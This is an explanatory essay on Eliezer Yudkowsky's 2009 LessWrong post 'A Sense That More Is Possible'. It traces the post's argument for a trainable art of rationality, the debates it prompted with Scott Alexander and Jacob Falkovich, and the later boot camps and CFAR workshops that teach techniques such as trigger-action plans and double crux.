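# "A Sense That More Is Possible": Yudkowsky's case for a trainable art of rationality

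## What the post argues

*A Sense That More Is Possible* is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published on the community blog LessWrong on 13 March 2009. He argues that people could systematize, drill and test clear thinking much as martial artists have done with fighting, and that those who trained this way would be visibly more capable than the people who now call themselves rationalists. LessWrong readers adopted the title as a phrase. In the LessWrong Wiki entry of the same name, it means the belief that humans could have a much more advanced art of rationality than anyone has yet developed.

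Yudkowsky started blogging in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, which he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He wrote most of the Sequences there, a long series of linked essays on how human reasoning goes wrong and what to do about it. He founded LessWrong in early 2009 so that readers could write posts too, and the site was only weeks old when the essay appeared. It is the second post in *The Craft and the Community*, the last part of the Sequences, where he asks whether people can learn and teach rationality and, if so, how much better they can get. The first post, "Raising the Sanity Waterline", appeared a day earlier.

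Yudkowsky uses "rationality" to mean two things, both of which he mentions in the essay's opening lines. Epistemic rationality is forming accurate beliefs. Instrumental rationality is acting to bring the world closer to what one values. A person can have one without the other, as when a smoker knows the mortality figures but keeps smoking.

Yudkowsky asks why there are martial arts schools but no "rationality dojos" (a dojo is a martial arts training hall). He had asked this in his first blog post, *The Martial Art of Rationality*, on 22 November 2006, and answered mainly that skill in thinking is harder to check. A tae kwon do student either breaks the board or doesn't, and a teacher can see a badly made fist and correct it. In the 2009 essay, he keeps this explanation but ranks it second.

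### The argument in four steps

Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Even the best rationalists are weak beside the masters of mature fields.
2. They are weak because they have improvised on their own, and not because human thinking can't get much better.
3. Systematic training would therefore make people visibly more capable.
4. Three things have blocked it: too few people believe such an art is possible, success is hard to verify, and rationalists work badly in groups.

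Yudkowsky comes at the weakness of rationalists through a complaint he often heard. People told him they had known a couple of rational people, who didn't seem any happier for it. He replies that they were probably thinking of an Objectivist (a follower of the novelist Ayn Rand), an ordinary scientist or an ordinary atheist, and that this isn't much rationality. Ask that they be able to derive Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and he guesses that some 98 percent would drop out. Yet the theorem is elementary. The probability that a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E both hold is P(H|E) × P(E), and it is also P(E|H) × P(H). Set the two equal, divide by P(E), and you have it:

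P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Yudkowsky saw a hint of something better in a few senior researchers: Robyn Dawes, who studied judgment and decision making, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, and John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology. But he doubted that anyone had mastered rationality nearly as well as the mathematician John Conway had mastered mathematics. He was comparing people's skill in their own fields, not saying that mathematicians are the ideal rationalists, as one reader of a later rerun of the post thought. In his view, rationalists probably draw on less knowledge than a nuclear engineer does, and they don't practise like an Olympic runner, or maybe even like an ordinary tennis professional.

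This is easy to accept as a description of 2009, although it rests on Yudkowsky's impressions. Nobody had a scale for comparing Dawes with Conway. A commenter on the LessWrong post called formidability subjective and suspected that intelligent people are slower to see it in others.

### Poor training or a low ceiling?

The post's argument depends mainly on its claim about causes. Yudkowsky says each rationalist has put together a set of skills alone, and one mind can only do so much. He adds that a first-degree black belt gets more systematic training in hitting people than any rationalist gets in thinking.

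Yudkowsky claims to know one part of the art himself. He calls it "reduction of confusing cognitions", which roughly means taking a question that baffles people and working out what in their thinking makes it baffling. He compares himself to a fighter who can punch through brick but kicks, throws and blocks like a casual street fighter. He says that building this one skill from scratch took so much effort that he has no room in his life to build another. In *Go Forth and Create the Art*, which closed the series in April, he wrote that more of the art was still missing than present. The two gaps that bothered him most were coordinating groups and defeating akrasia, the failure to do what one has judged best.

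All this is decent evidence that the art was undeveloped in 2009. It says little about how far anyone could develop it. Suppose that human thinking has a low ceiling, so that an intelligent, educated person is already about as good as training could make them. One would then look around and find no formidable rationalists, just as Yudkowsky did. Bayes's theorem makes the difficulty exact, because it implies that an observation shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give it:

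new odds = old odds × P(E | undeveloped art) / P(E | low ceiling)

Both hypotheses make the absence of formidable rationalists nearly certain, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. One commenter in the same thread took the low-ceiling view, arguing that people who care about rationality are mostly rational already and that more training won't improve them much. Scott Alexander, another early LessWrong writer, made a fuller case against high hopes the following month in *Extreme Rationality*.

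Yudkowsky does offer something that looks like support. Daniel Burfoot, also a LessWrong contributor, had suggested that the lack of training explains why intelligence seems to matter so much in rationality. When everyone improvises, intelligence is most of what is left to tell people apart. The reasoning is sound, and a simple model shows how it works. Let a person's rationality be R = aI + bT + e, where I is intelligence, T is training, e is everything else, and the three vary independently. Then

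Var(R) = a²Var(I) + b²Var(T) + Var(e)

If almost nobody has trained, Var(T) is near zero and the middle term drops out, so intelligence explains a larger share of the remaining differences. Similarly, the biggest child usually wins a schoolyard fight when none of the children have trained. But the middle term drops out whatever the size of b, the amount by which training helps, and Yudkowsky needs b to be large. Burfoot's suggestion therefore answers the objection that rationality is only intelligence under another name, but leaves open how much training could help. It does predict that intelligence should explain less in a group whose members have trained for very different lengths of time.

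*The Martial Art of Rationality* gives a better reason to blame poor development. Yudkowsky argued that the art works on machinery all human brains share, and that the science of this machinery is young. He had in mind the psychology of heuristics and biases (mental shortcuts and the predictable errors they cause), Bayesian probability theory, and evolutionary and social psychology. If these materials became available only in the last few decades, we can infer little about the limits of an art of rationality from the centuries without one. He admitted that the materials are awkward to use, and compared the task to inventing a martial art out of physics, game theory and human anatomy.

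Some of the first commenters doubted that poor thinking was what held people back. One wrote in the 2009 thread that even a downright stupid person can think of fifty ways to improve their life, such as quitting smoking, studying harder or going on a diet, and that most would work if the person only did them. Another described several people who planned dismally and whose beliefs bore little relation to reality, yet who feared no task and almost never procrastinated. Yudkowsky answered the point about akrasia, the failure to do what one judges best, by classing it as part of "kicking", an art he had not learned but thought ought to exist. He can fairly do so because his definition of rationality includes instrumental rationality. But if every shortfall in a rationalist's life counts as a branch of the art still to be invented, no number of disappointments can count against the claim that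 the complete art would work.

The prediction that training would make people visibly stronger has the same problem. Yudkowsky names nobody whom such training has made formidable. He had a sense that it should be possible, which he says he had from the beginning. According to the summaries of *The Craft and the Community*, he later gave a reason why early successes might be missing. The theorems supporting ideal probability and decision theory hold for the perfect versions, and no theorem guarantees that each small step toward them leaves a person better off. He thought huge gains were available, but only after a lot of progress. Both Yudkowsky and a sceptic would then expect modest results from a modest course. Only something like the trial he sketches in the essay, with a three-month program and a survey five years later, could distinguish between their views.

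### Which obstacle comes first

Yudkowsky gives three explanations for the missing art of rationality and ranks a lack of aspiration first. People don't think rationality should have as much knowledge behind it as nuclear engineering, or be practiced as hard as a grandmaster practices chess. They treat it as one more hobbyhorse for parties, and when rationalists turn out unimpressive, they don't conclude that they must be doing something wrong. The second explanation is that it's difficult to verify success, or to tell which of two schools is stronger. The third is that rationalists work badly in groups. He returned to this a week later and, according to the series summaries, complained that the atheists, libertarians, programmers and science fiction fans around him were stunningly bad at joint projects, in part because they voice disagreement eagerly and keep agreement to themselves.

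Yet earlier in *A Sense That More Is Possible*, Yudkowsky calls the difficulty of testing "the chief obstacle", and even "the essential, blocking obstacle". The two rankings are consistent if testing is the chief obstacle to developing methods that are shown to work, while missing aspiration explains why hardly anyone has started. People who have never imagined an art of thinking won't devise tests for it.

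Yudkowsky's own history of the martial arts, however, suggests that feedback mattered more than aspiration. He writes that the founders of the fighting schools made progress where a thousand other aspirations failed because they could tell when they had hit someone. On that account, ambition was common and feedback was rare, so a community that acquired the ambition without a test would probably fail too. Tests may also produce ambition. One commenter on the post remarked that if there were public measures of success at rationality, ordinary status seeking and the wish to avoid embarrassment could get people to apply their skills. Putting aspiration first makes sense as an appeal to readers, who could aim higher immediately but would need time to invent a test, though it is less convincing as an explanation of why the art did not exist.

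### How far the martial arts comparison holds

The comparison with martial arts fits well where it relies on what people have in common. Anyone with a working hand can learn to make a fist, and clever people make the errors that psychologists study, as dull people do. Drill is harder to adapt, because a student can practise estimating probabilities or looking for evidence against a favourite belief, but the teacher sees only the student's report of the inference. Grading is harder still. A commenter in the 2009 thread proposed testing students for well-understood biases, but conceded that some of the tests fail on people who already know about them, as these students surely would.

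Thinking mostly lacks regular, realistic contests with a clear winner. People compete at chess and in financial markets, but winning there shows skill at chess or knowledge of a company at least as much as general ability to think. A reader of the rerun of *The Martial Art of Rationality* asked what a trained rationalist can beat, given that a trained martial artist can beat a larger opponent or break a thick board. Some answered that the rationalist can withstand misleading questions and tempting but wrong arguments; others spoke of matching beliefs to reality, or of achieving one's goals. Another reader observed that believing true things, achieving goals and inducing well-being are not identical, so competitors would need to agree on what counts as winning before they could hold a contest.

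Many real dojos also don't test whether their students can fight. A commenter on the 2009 essay wrote that few American karate schools let students hit anyone except through a lot of padding, that competition is usually optional, and that they had seen students reach advanced belts with no real fighting ability. A school can therefore have a syllabus and award belts without teaching the skill the belts are supposed to certify. Yudkowsky knew of this danger, and his next post, published later the same day, discussed an essay by the philosopher Gillian Russell on how martial artists come to trust techniques they cannot test.

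Readers also questioned the motive Yudkowsky attributed to students. Under the 2006 post, one objected that he was taking the dojos' advertising at face value. Most people train to feel they can win fights, this reader argued, and would study rationality only for similar ends, such as winning arguments, making money or understanding baseball statistics. Another, who had done judo as a child, thought a dojo could still work, since recruits who came to win arguments might grow interested in being right. A third recalled the sophists, the teachers of ancient Greece who promised victory in debate, and warned that the skills that win arguments are not necessarily those of rationality. By 2009 Yudkowsky had partly conceded the first reader's point, writing that martial arts schools fill up with people who want to hit. If that objection is right, telling people that more is possible won't fill a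 rationality dojo unless they also see what they could win.

Four days after the essay, Hanson raised a different problem, which remains even if the art is possible. He wrote in *Rational Me or We* that most people stay safe by living in peaceful neighborhoods and paying somebody else to learn martial arts, rather than by learning to fight. He thought the search for truth could work the same way, through subsidized prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a shared estimate of probability. Each person could then specialize and rely on the market for everything else, with specialists looking for each bias.

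Yudkowsky replied in the comments that one can build more interesting systems out of "smarter bricks", and that a civilization able to support such institutions did not yet exist. He estimated that in a world of six billion people, an institution that needs a million rational supporters must recruit everyone above roughly the 99.98th percentile, and he judged that people at that level were not rational enough to sustain it. Another commenter pointed out that paramedics are better trained than bystanders, but a bystander who knows CPR is already there when someone's heart stops. That is a good argument for teaching the basics widely, and a short course would cover them. But Yudkowsky hoped to start with people at about the 98th percentile and raise them to much higher levels, so his answer to Hanson works only if training can make people who are already fairly rational much more so.

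## How much could better thinking do for people?

Scott Alexander doubted that training could do much for people who were already fairly rational. He published *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* on 9 April 2009, less than four weeks after Yudkowsky's essay. He had lost patience with another post, in which Yudkowsky wanted rationality teachers to have succeeded at something other than rationality.

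Alexander coined "x-rationality" for the techniques and theories learned from Overcoming Bias, LessWrong or similar formal study, beyond what an intelligent, science-literate person already has. He granted that going from hopeless irrationality to that ordinary level brings enormous benefits, and questioned only the benefit of going further. He counted practical benefits, such as money, status, popularity and scientific discovery. He left out truth, philosophy and the satisfaction of understanding things, although he credited his own reading with "countless clarity-of-mind benefits". This excludes much of what Yudkowsky means by epistemic rationality, but it is still a fair test of the claim that trained people would be visibly more capable, because a clearer view of metaphysics doesn't make someone look more capable to others.

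### The evidence in 2009

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, asked readers to list the good that x-rationality had done them. Only a handful answered, and most of the benefits they listed weren't very practical. Anna Salamon, who had an impressive list herself, was surprised by the result, because placebo effects and lucky timing alone should have produced a few reports of cured headaches. Alexander added that people who have spent a long time on a subject want to believe it helped. All of these effects would increase the number of reports, so a short list is some evidence against large and common benefits. It isn't strong evidence, because Overcoming Bias was less than three years old and reading a blog is not much training.

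Alexander also found a precedent in Alfred Korzybski, who founded General Semantics, an earlier program for thinking more clearly by noticing how words mislead. Korzybski had plenty of the ambition that Yudkowsky thought was missing, and claimed that his program could have prevented the Second World War. As far as Alexander could tell, Korzybski's followers did not include an unusual number of geniuses, and the only one to gain great fame and fortune was L. Ron Hubbard. Hubbard kept the idea of purging confusions from the mind, replaced the substance with what Alexander calls "attractive flim-flam", and founded Scientology. This is only one school, which Alexander judges from general knowledge, and he concedes that the study of rationality had expanded vastly over the previous fifty years.

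### Why clear thinking might not pay

Alexander thought akrasia was the biggest reason. He compared willpower to the limiting reagent in a chemical reaction, since adding more of the other ingredients makes no more product once it runs out. Someone who already knows they should be studying gains little from a better way to decide what to do. Yudkowsky counts overcoming akrasia as part of the art, but Alexander didn't see why it should be the same art rather than a related one. Under either definition, training in everything else will disappoint if nobody has a method for defeating akrasia.

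Alexander saw that lack of willpower couldn't be the full explanation, because anyone who could reliably pick winning stocks would need only enough willpower to call a broker. He added that most people are rational enough for their own purposes. They may talk nonsense about politics or religion, but they become careful when their own business is at stake. He drew on Hanson's distinction between "near" thinking, about concrete things at hand, and "far" thinking, about abstract or distant ones. A pool player doesn't solve differential equations before a shot, and studying calculus won't make anyone a good player. By Alexander's account, Isaac Newton became the greatest scientist who ever lived despite having no formal theory of rationality and a hopelessly irrational private life.

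Success also depends on height, hairstyle, social skills, intelligence and much else, and this noise can obscure any benefit from x-rationality. Alexander wasn't sure that x-rationality mattered more than dressing well. One reply is that a good x-rationalist would notice that fashion matters and study it, but he answered that an ordinary sensible person could do that too.

Alexander ended by proposing an experiment. For a week or a month, readers would make a tick mark for every conscious decision that took at least a few seconds of serious thought. They would note whether they made it rationally, whether they made it x-rationally, meaning there was at least a 33 percent chance that the special techniques changed the result, and whether they then did what they had decided. Alexander tried this for a few days. He made fewer conscious decisions than he'd thought, seldom applied any rationality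 to them, almost never used x-rationality, and didn't follow through very consistently when he did.

He called the experiment terribly controlled and easy to rig. It also leaves out something important. The total benefit of x-rationality is roughly

benefit = decisions × share it changes × share carried out × average gain

and the tick marks measure only the first three terms. A person who uses x-rationality once a year, to choose a career or turn down a ruinous investment, might gain more than one who uses it daily on small things. A few days of ticks would probably miss this.

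### What a correlation of 0.1 would mean

Alexander guessed that x-rationality and success have a correlation "probably closer to 0.1 than to 1", or perhaps 0.2 in some businesses like finance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. At 0.1 that is 1 percent, and at 0.2 it is 4 percent. If both quantities follow a bell curve, then

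expected success = r × x-rationality

where r is the correlation and each quantity is in standard deviations from the average. Someone one standard deviation above average in x-rationality is ahead of about 84 percent of people. At r = 0.1 we should expect that person to be 0.1 standard deviations above average in success, or at about the 54th percentile. At r = 0.2 it would be the 58th. Even a master three standard deviations up, roughly one person in 740, would come out at only the 62nd percentile if r is 0.1. Nobody would notice such people in a crowd.

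The number is a guess, and nobody had a test of x-rationality. Even a measured correlation wouldn't show how much x-rationality helps. Successful people may take it up because they are clever and curious, which would make it look more useful than it is, or people may turn to it because their lives are going badly, which would hide a real benefit. Alexander said he couldn't think of anyone who started out merely above average and became successful because of x-rationality.

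Most importantly, the guess is about the art as it stood in 2009, when hardly anyone had trained, so it is a poor guide to what a developed art could do. Alexander allowed that some development of the art might produce the superhuman figures of fiction, but he wrote that people wouldn't get there by "trying to overcome biases really really hard", just as a swimmer doesn't cross the Pacific by swimming harder.

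### The first replies

One commenter answered with a list of predictably poor decisions that training ought to fix. People try to persuade others by explaining what they themselves want. They spend years training for a job "to make more money" without looking up what it pays or their odds of getting it. They decide they are bad at something and stop learning, and they worry about sharks but drive too close to the car in front. These errors are ordinary, and avoiding several of them takes little willpower, so the list is a good answer to the claim that practical judgment is already adequate. Another reader objected that reading the list might do as much good as reading both blogs in full, which would take at least 256 times as long. A third replied that the list was only a sample, and that learning the pattern behind it might be better.

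A different reply questioned whether we should look for rationality among the most successful people. If only lottery winners got rich, and tickets returned less on average than they cost, sensible people wouldn't buy them. Everyone at the top would then be irrational, even though rational people would do better on average. So Yudkowsky's slogan that "rationalists should win" could mean either that they do better on average or that more of them reach the top. Another commenter called rationality the art of not being stupid, and on that view its practitioners would mostly avoid disasters.

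*When is rationality useful?* (2019) develops a similar idea. It defines a mistake as doing unusually badly, and argues that rationality helps most where there is little feedback. It helps least where people learn faster by trial and error than by reasoning, as in chess or starting a company, or where success takes years of dedicated work. If this is right, much of the advantage of training may come from avoiding errors, which outsiders can't see. Rationality would then be worth having, but the prediction that its students would look formidable would be weaker.

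A LessWrong contributor called badger answered Alexander the same day in a post titled *Extreme Rationality: It Could Be Great*. Badger argued that large subjects develop by alternating between theory and application, as calculus did with the study of motion. Badger thought x-rationality was at a junior high school level at best, and would count as a success once someone could reach doctoral expertise in it by age 25 or 30. Yudkowsky wondered in the comments whether people might have to read the material at 15 and grow up with it, in which case he might see master rationalists "coming out of the woodwork" in five years. Another commenter suspected that speaking of an art of rationality was a category error, like speaking of an art of breathing. This commenter pointed out that mathematicians can improve the formal theory of rationality generation after generation without anyone's thinking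 getting better.

### Theory without practice

Yudkowsky also replied under Alexander's post that his techniques were by-products of his work on artificial intelligence, and that he had not designed them as a complete art for improving everyday life. Later that month, he wrote in *Go Forth and Create the Art* that he suspected nobody could develop the art just by sitting and thinking about how to fight akrasia. They would have to be trying to do something else, perhaps something hard enough to break their old understanding. On this view, readers who wanted the art to improve their lives in general were starting with the wrong goal.

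In the preface to *Rationality* (2015), the book edition of the Sequences, Yudkowsky listed his mistakes. The largest was not realizing that the big problem was how to practice this way of thinking, rather than how to know the theory. The next was choosing grand, abstract examples when people learn skills more easily on problems close to them. He had also written too much about belief and too little about action. He still thought the essays had helped a surprising number of people, and summed up the result as "It didn't work reliably, but it worked sometimes." His admission about practice is odd, because he had been comparing rationality to a martial art since 2006. Since most readers had never trained, a believer has some reason to discount the poor results of 2009, but the Sequences also can't show what training would achieve.

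Alexander took up the same theme in *The Craft And The Codex* (2018). He reported that many rationalists felt they had made the least progress on the art itself. Research on making AI safe had become a scientific field, and effective altruism, the movement to do good by evidence and calculation, had money and professional staff, while the art of rationality was still "a couple of people writing blog posts". He compared the art to fencing, which takes a little theory and a lot of practice, and suggested that arguing over hard public controversies on his blog was a kind of sparring. Readers had to decide how far to trust a famous expert or discount a biased one, and he hoped that checking back on the cases that got settled would improve their intuitions. He admitted that he had thought of this justification after the fact. Many controversies also never get settled, so readers would often not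 find out whether they had been right.

### Basketball and the 25 percent raise

Jacob Falkovich, who writes the blog Putanumonit, made the fullest case for the optimists in *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (2019). He imagines a world that has forgotten basketball training. Scholars there explain differences in skill by genes and incentives, and catalogue the biases in people's jump shots, but they assume nobody can improve. When a few people start practicing, onlookers mock them for still missing shots. Falkovich was arguing partly against Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose research on biases supplied much of the material in the Sequences, and who strongly doubted that people could learn to avoid those biases.

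Falkovich thought Alexander expected too much. In a survey of readers of Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, 15 percent of those who had come from LessWrong had made over $1,000 from cryptocurrency, and 3 percent over $100,000. LessWrong had discussed Bitcoin in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents. Alexander gave the community a C for missing most of the opportunity. Falkovich gave it an A because he estimated that at most 1 percent of Americans had done as well. A better comparison would be with young programmers who never read LessWrong, but neither writer had those figures.

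He also asked how large an effect a correlation of 0.1 represents. When he raised the incomes of all the rationalists in the survey data by 25 percent, the correlation between being a rationalist and income rose only from −0.01 to 0.02. By his calculation, a correlation of 0.1 would require tripling their incomes. So a benefit as large as a 25 percent raise could be invisible in a chart of the whole group.

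The result depends heavily on the scale. A correlation on raw incomes gives great weight to the few very rich, which is presumably why a 25 percent raise hardly registers. Logarithms treat equal percentage differences equally. Suppose that the logarithms of income have a standard deviation of 1, that rationalists are a quarter of the group, and that they start out earning the same as everyone else. For small differences,

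r ≈ d × √(p(1 − p))

where d is the gap between the groups in standard deviations and p is the rationalists' share. A 25 percent raise makes d = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22, so r ≈ 0.22 × 0.43 ≈ 0.10. On that scale Falkovich's 25 percent and Alexander's 0.1 are nearly the same guess.

Alexander and Falkovich disagreed less than their titles suggest. Alexander replied that in 2009 he had been arguing against claims that rationalists could become billionaires with minimal work or unify physics after a couple of years of study. He was less opposed to the idea that they might do 10 percent better after a decent amount of effort. But he thought the basketball analogy worked against Falkovich, since shooting baskets is practice at basketball, while rationalist techniques are something people do instead of practicing. He doubted that a would-be salesman would often do better to spend the next hour examining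 mental blocks than selling.

Alexander also doubted that a small community could find easy ways to win money, friends or love that everyone else had missed for 4,000 years. Falkovich answered that few people have a strong incentive to help you build a good relationship, so nobody has perfected the advice. Another commenter gave the example of trigger-action plans, in which a person decides in advance to do one thing when another happens. The idea is very simple, yet according to the commenter, nobody clearly formulated it until 1999. Alexander conceded that he might be wrong about this case.

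They differed more over how gains accumulate. Falkovich expected about 3 percent a year, which compounds to 27 percent over eight years and roughly triples a person's results between college and age 55. Alexander had predicted in 2009 that training in statistics and biases might improve performance in some fields by 10 to 20 percent, with most of the gain in the first year. Alexander's curve seems more plausible, because skills usually improve quickly at first and slowly later. Falkovich gives no measurements of anyone improving at a steady 3 percent. Falkovich credited rationality with massive improvements in his own life, but Alexander thought he would have done as well by applying the same intelligence and motivation to some other philosophy of self-improvement. Falkovich later added to the post that LessWrong readers are an unusual group and that the method probably won't work for most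 people.

The argument has continued in later posts that link to *Extreme Rationality*, including "No Really, Why Aren't Rationalists Winning?" (November 2018) and "Extreme Rationality: Still Not That Great" (June 2026).

### Whether the promise does harm

A promise of great gains can also hurt the people who believe it. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with groups on the edges of the rationalist community. One group, the Zizians, has links to six violent deaths. Another, Leverage Research, set out to build a complete theory of psychology and ended with factions fighting each other through occult rituals. Brennan, who is a rationalist, puts some of the blame on what the Sequences implicitly promise: "There is an art of thinking better, and we've figured it out." Brennan takes this to mean that people who learn the art can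 solve all their problems and join an elite that shapes humanity's future. Brennan calls this untrue and thinks the community has no mental tricks beyond those in an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook.

Brennan argues that the promise of better thinking appeals most to people with serious problems, such as mental illness, unemployment or nowhere stable to live. Some want a trustworthy authority to remake their thinking, find only ordinary people at the meetups, and are then easily exploited by anyone who offers more. But Brennan's interviews also describe someone who did well. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined an early rationalist group house, and he sincerely believed in the art. He learned to program and got steadily better. Brennan concludes that he fared better because of how his community used his idealism. Isolation, endless conversations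 about members' psychology and a belief that the world was at stake all contributed to the problems in the groups that went wrong. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only dysfunctional in more interesting ways, but ten interviews are too few to establish whether that is true.

Yudkowsky's essay treats the art as still undeveloped, so it doesn't make the promise in Brennan's words. The publisher's description of *Rationality* is similarly cautious, suggesting only that humanity "may finally be ready to synthesize the martial art of mind". Readers could still get the stronger impression from Yudkowsky's stories about an order of Bayesian masters. Alexander was already joking in 2009 that these masters were supposed to develop quantum gravity in a month.

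But an unfinished art is also dangerous, because readers may try to finish it themselves. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of both groups, told Brennan that rationalists who distrust mainstream thinking may decide to work everything out for themselves, and that some of them can't do it well. Leverage's researchers invented mental techniques and tried them on one another in debugging sessions that could last hours. According to Brennan, most of the groups that stayed healthy had an outside task they could clearly fail at, such as writing software or building a giant dome in the desert.

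## The schools and practice groups that followed

Two years after the essay, the Singularity Institute tried to run a school of rationality, a ten-week *Rationality Boot Camp* that it announced in March 2011 for that summer. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which by then worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The camp was close to the three-month program he had sketched, at least in length.

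Participants would train six days a week. They would practice betting at the right odds, meditate, learn to draw to notice overlooked details, and try Rejection Therapy, which means making requests you know people will refuse. The organizers hoped to produce "formidable rationalists" and promised A/B tests, comparing groups that did different exercises, to "begin the tradition of evidence-based rationality training".

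The camp took at most ten people. With five in each group, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63 standard deviations

so by the usual 5 percent test, one exercise would have to beat another by nearly 1.5 standard deviations before anyone could tell the result from luck. Few teaching methods differ by that much. One LessWrong commenter later complained that the organizers seemed to have lost interest in testing by the time the camp began. Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, said that she and some of the campers had spent part of the summer trying to develop measures of rationality.

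A participant described the camp that November, in a thread titled *Rationality Dojo Examples?* (2011). Sessions took up three to six hours a day and covered subjects ranging from Bayes's theorem and microeconomics to fashion, persuasion, cognitive behavioral therapy and starting a business. The participant still used much of the material but had stopped training. They seemed to be more successful than before, but didn't know whether the camp was the reason.

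The house the institute had rented for the boot camp came with a free week at the start, so Salamon and two other instructors used that week to run a shorter camp first, the *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011). They received 112 applications for just over 20 places. They planned eight three-hour sessions on rationality, five on social skills and three on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Commenters on the boot camp had already asked for something like this. One calculated that ten weeks at army hours would total 660 hours of training, and advised the organizers to get a one-week program working first. Nearly all later courses were also short.

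### How CFAR began

By August 2011 the institute planned to hand this teaching to a new organization. The founders had incorporated it in July as the Feynman Foundation, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* compiled by Issa Rice. In January 2012 Yudkowsky was still asking LessWrong readers for a better name, in *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*. He wrote that the organization would develop "rationality katas" for local meetups, high schools and colleges. A kata is a set sequence of movements that martial artists drill.

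It became the Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, that spring. CFAR's own history, quoted in the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry, names Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch as the founders. LessWrong's *Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* page also lists Yudkowsky as a co-founder. He designed exercises and taught alongside all four at the 2012 *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*.

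The team wanted students to practice subskills one at a time, the way algebra students spend a day on exponents. To build a kata, designers chose a skill, invented exercises that made people use it, and wrote many examples. They turned these into a 90-minute session, tried it on an audience, made large changes and tried it again. The first session they completed covered sunk costs, which are money or effort already spent that can't be recovered. After working through short stories, students paired up to look for sunk costs in their own lives.

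Good exercises were hard to invent, so in March 2012 the CFAR team offered prizes. The first announcement, *SotW*, promised $50 for any suggestion the team tested and $500 for any it adopted. Ideas for testing whether someone had acquired a skill could also win.

One reader objected to this order because Yudkowsky had called testing the essential obstacle. Without a test, the reader argued, any guru's students will get better at noticing whatever the guru teaches them to notice. Salamon replied that a dance class had improved her dancing without measuring it, and that writing exercises didn't make the lack of measures any worse. But dancers usually get faster feedback than people choosing a career, who may not discover a mistake for years.

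Yudkowsky's essay probably influenced these efforts less than the resemblance suggests. The organizers used its vocabulary, and one reader of *Rationality Boot Camp* imagined dojos and "a greater future where more is possible". But according to the announcements of the 2011 camps, which don't mention the essay, the institute paid for the minicamp because it needed capable people to research AI risk or fund the work. Jennifer Kahn wrote in a 2016 New York Times article, quoted in Rice's timeline, that Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and that Salamon volunteered in 2011 to work out how to overcome this.

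In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon says she took up the work "initially at Eliezer's suggestion", so that people who worried about AI risk would have company and feel less cut off from everyone else. So there is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced CFAR, but much less that this essay did. The institute already ran a fellowship for visitors and would probably have trained people in some form without the essay, though perhaps not with katas.

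### What a workshop teaches

CFAR's standard workshop is a four-and-a-half-day residential retreat for about 25 guests, with a dozen or so staff and volunteers. From 2012 to 2020 it cost $3,900. In those years, close to 2,000 people came to about sixty CFAR retreats of four days or longer. The founders had first hoped to reach hundreds of thousands through clubs and schools, but by 2012 they had mostly turned to people willing to pay and practice.

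*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* is an attendee's account of a workshop in January 2026. In each class, one instructor gave six to ten students examples for about 20 minutes, and the students then practiced in pairs with a worksheet for about 40 minutes. Classes took around six hours a day, and in the evenings groups of three talked through their most important problems.

Trigger-action plans, or TAPs, are one of the simplest techniques. Suppose a man keeps agreeing to favors he later regrets. He first picks a trigger, which should be concrete and hard to miss. "When I'm overcommitted" is a bad trigger because he won't notice the moment it becomes true, but "when someone asks me for a favor" will do. Next he picks an action small enough to take immediately, such as saying "Let me check and tell you tomorrow." He imagines the request and his reply several times, until the request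 brings the reply to mind. After a week he looks at when the plan failed and changes the trigger or the action.

The man decides in advance, while he is calm, and then needs only to recognize the moment. This makes TAPs one of the few techniques aimed directly at the gap between deciding and doing, which Alexander thought limited everything else. They should help most with forgetting and hesitation. Someone who doesn't want to refuse favors can ignore the plan as easily as any other resolution.

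Double crux is a method for two people who disagree. A crux is a belief that, if you learned it was wrong, would change your mind about the main question. Suppose Ana thinks that she and her flatmate Ben should buy a car, and Ben thinks they shouldn't. Each looks for a crux of their own instead of attacking the other's reasons. Ana realizes that she would give up the idea if they were going to drive less than twice a week, and Ben realizes that he would agree to it if they were going to drive more often than that. How often they would drive is a double crux, a smaller question they disagree on whose answer would settle the larger one for both of them. They can estimate the answer by counting the taxis they took last month.

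Probability shows why this works. Let A be "we should buy a car" and B be "we would drive it at least twice a week". If both flatmates agree on how A depends on B, then

gap over A = [P(A|B) − P(A|not B)] × gap over B

Suppose Ana and Ben both put A, that they need a car, at 90 percent if B is true and 20 percent if it is false. Ana thinks B is 90 percent likely and Ben thinks it is 10 percent likely, so Ana should be 83 percent confident in A and Ben 27 percent. This 56-point difference is their 80-point difference over B multiplied by 0.7, the gap between 90 and 20 percent. It disappears if the taxi receipts lead them to agree on how likely B is. The method is less useful when people hold a belief for many weak reasons, because each reason then has little effect on their confidence and no single question will settle the disagreement. The Australian participant already knew the theory but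 found it much more useful to practice with a trusted partner, as both tried to spot the crux without losing track of the argument.

All this is very different from the program in *A Sense That More Is Possible*. Four days of classes come to about 24 hours, with perhaps an hour for each technique. Sixty days of boot camp at three to six hours a day would have come to between 180 and 360. CFAR's teachers also refined the course mainly by watching guests and adjusting, rather than by running two versions side by side and surveying the students five years later. (CFAR did run a small trial in 2012 and a follow-up study in 2015.)

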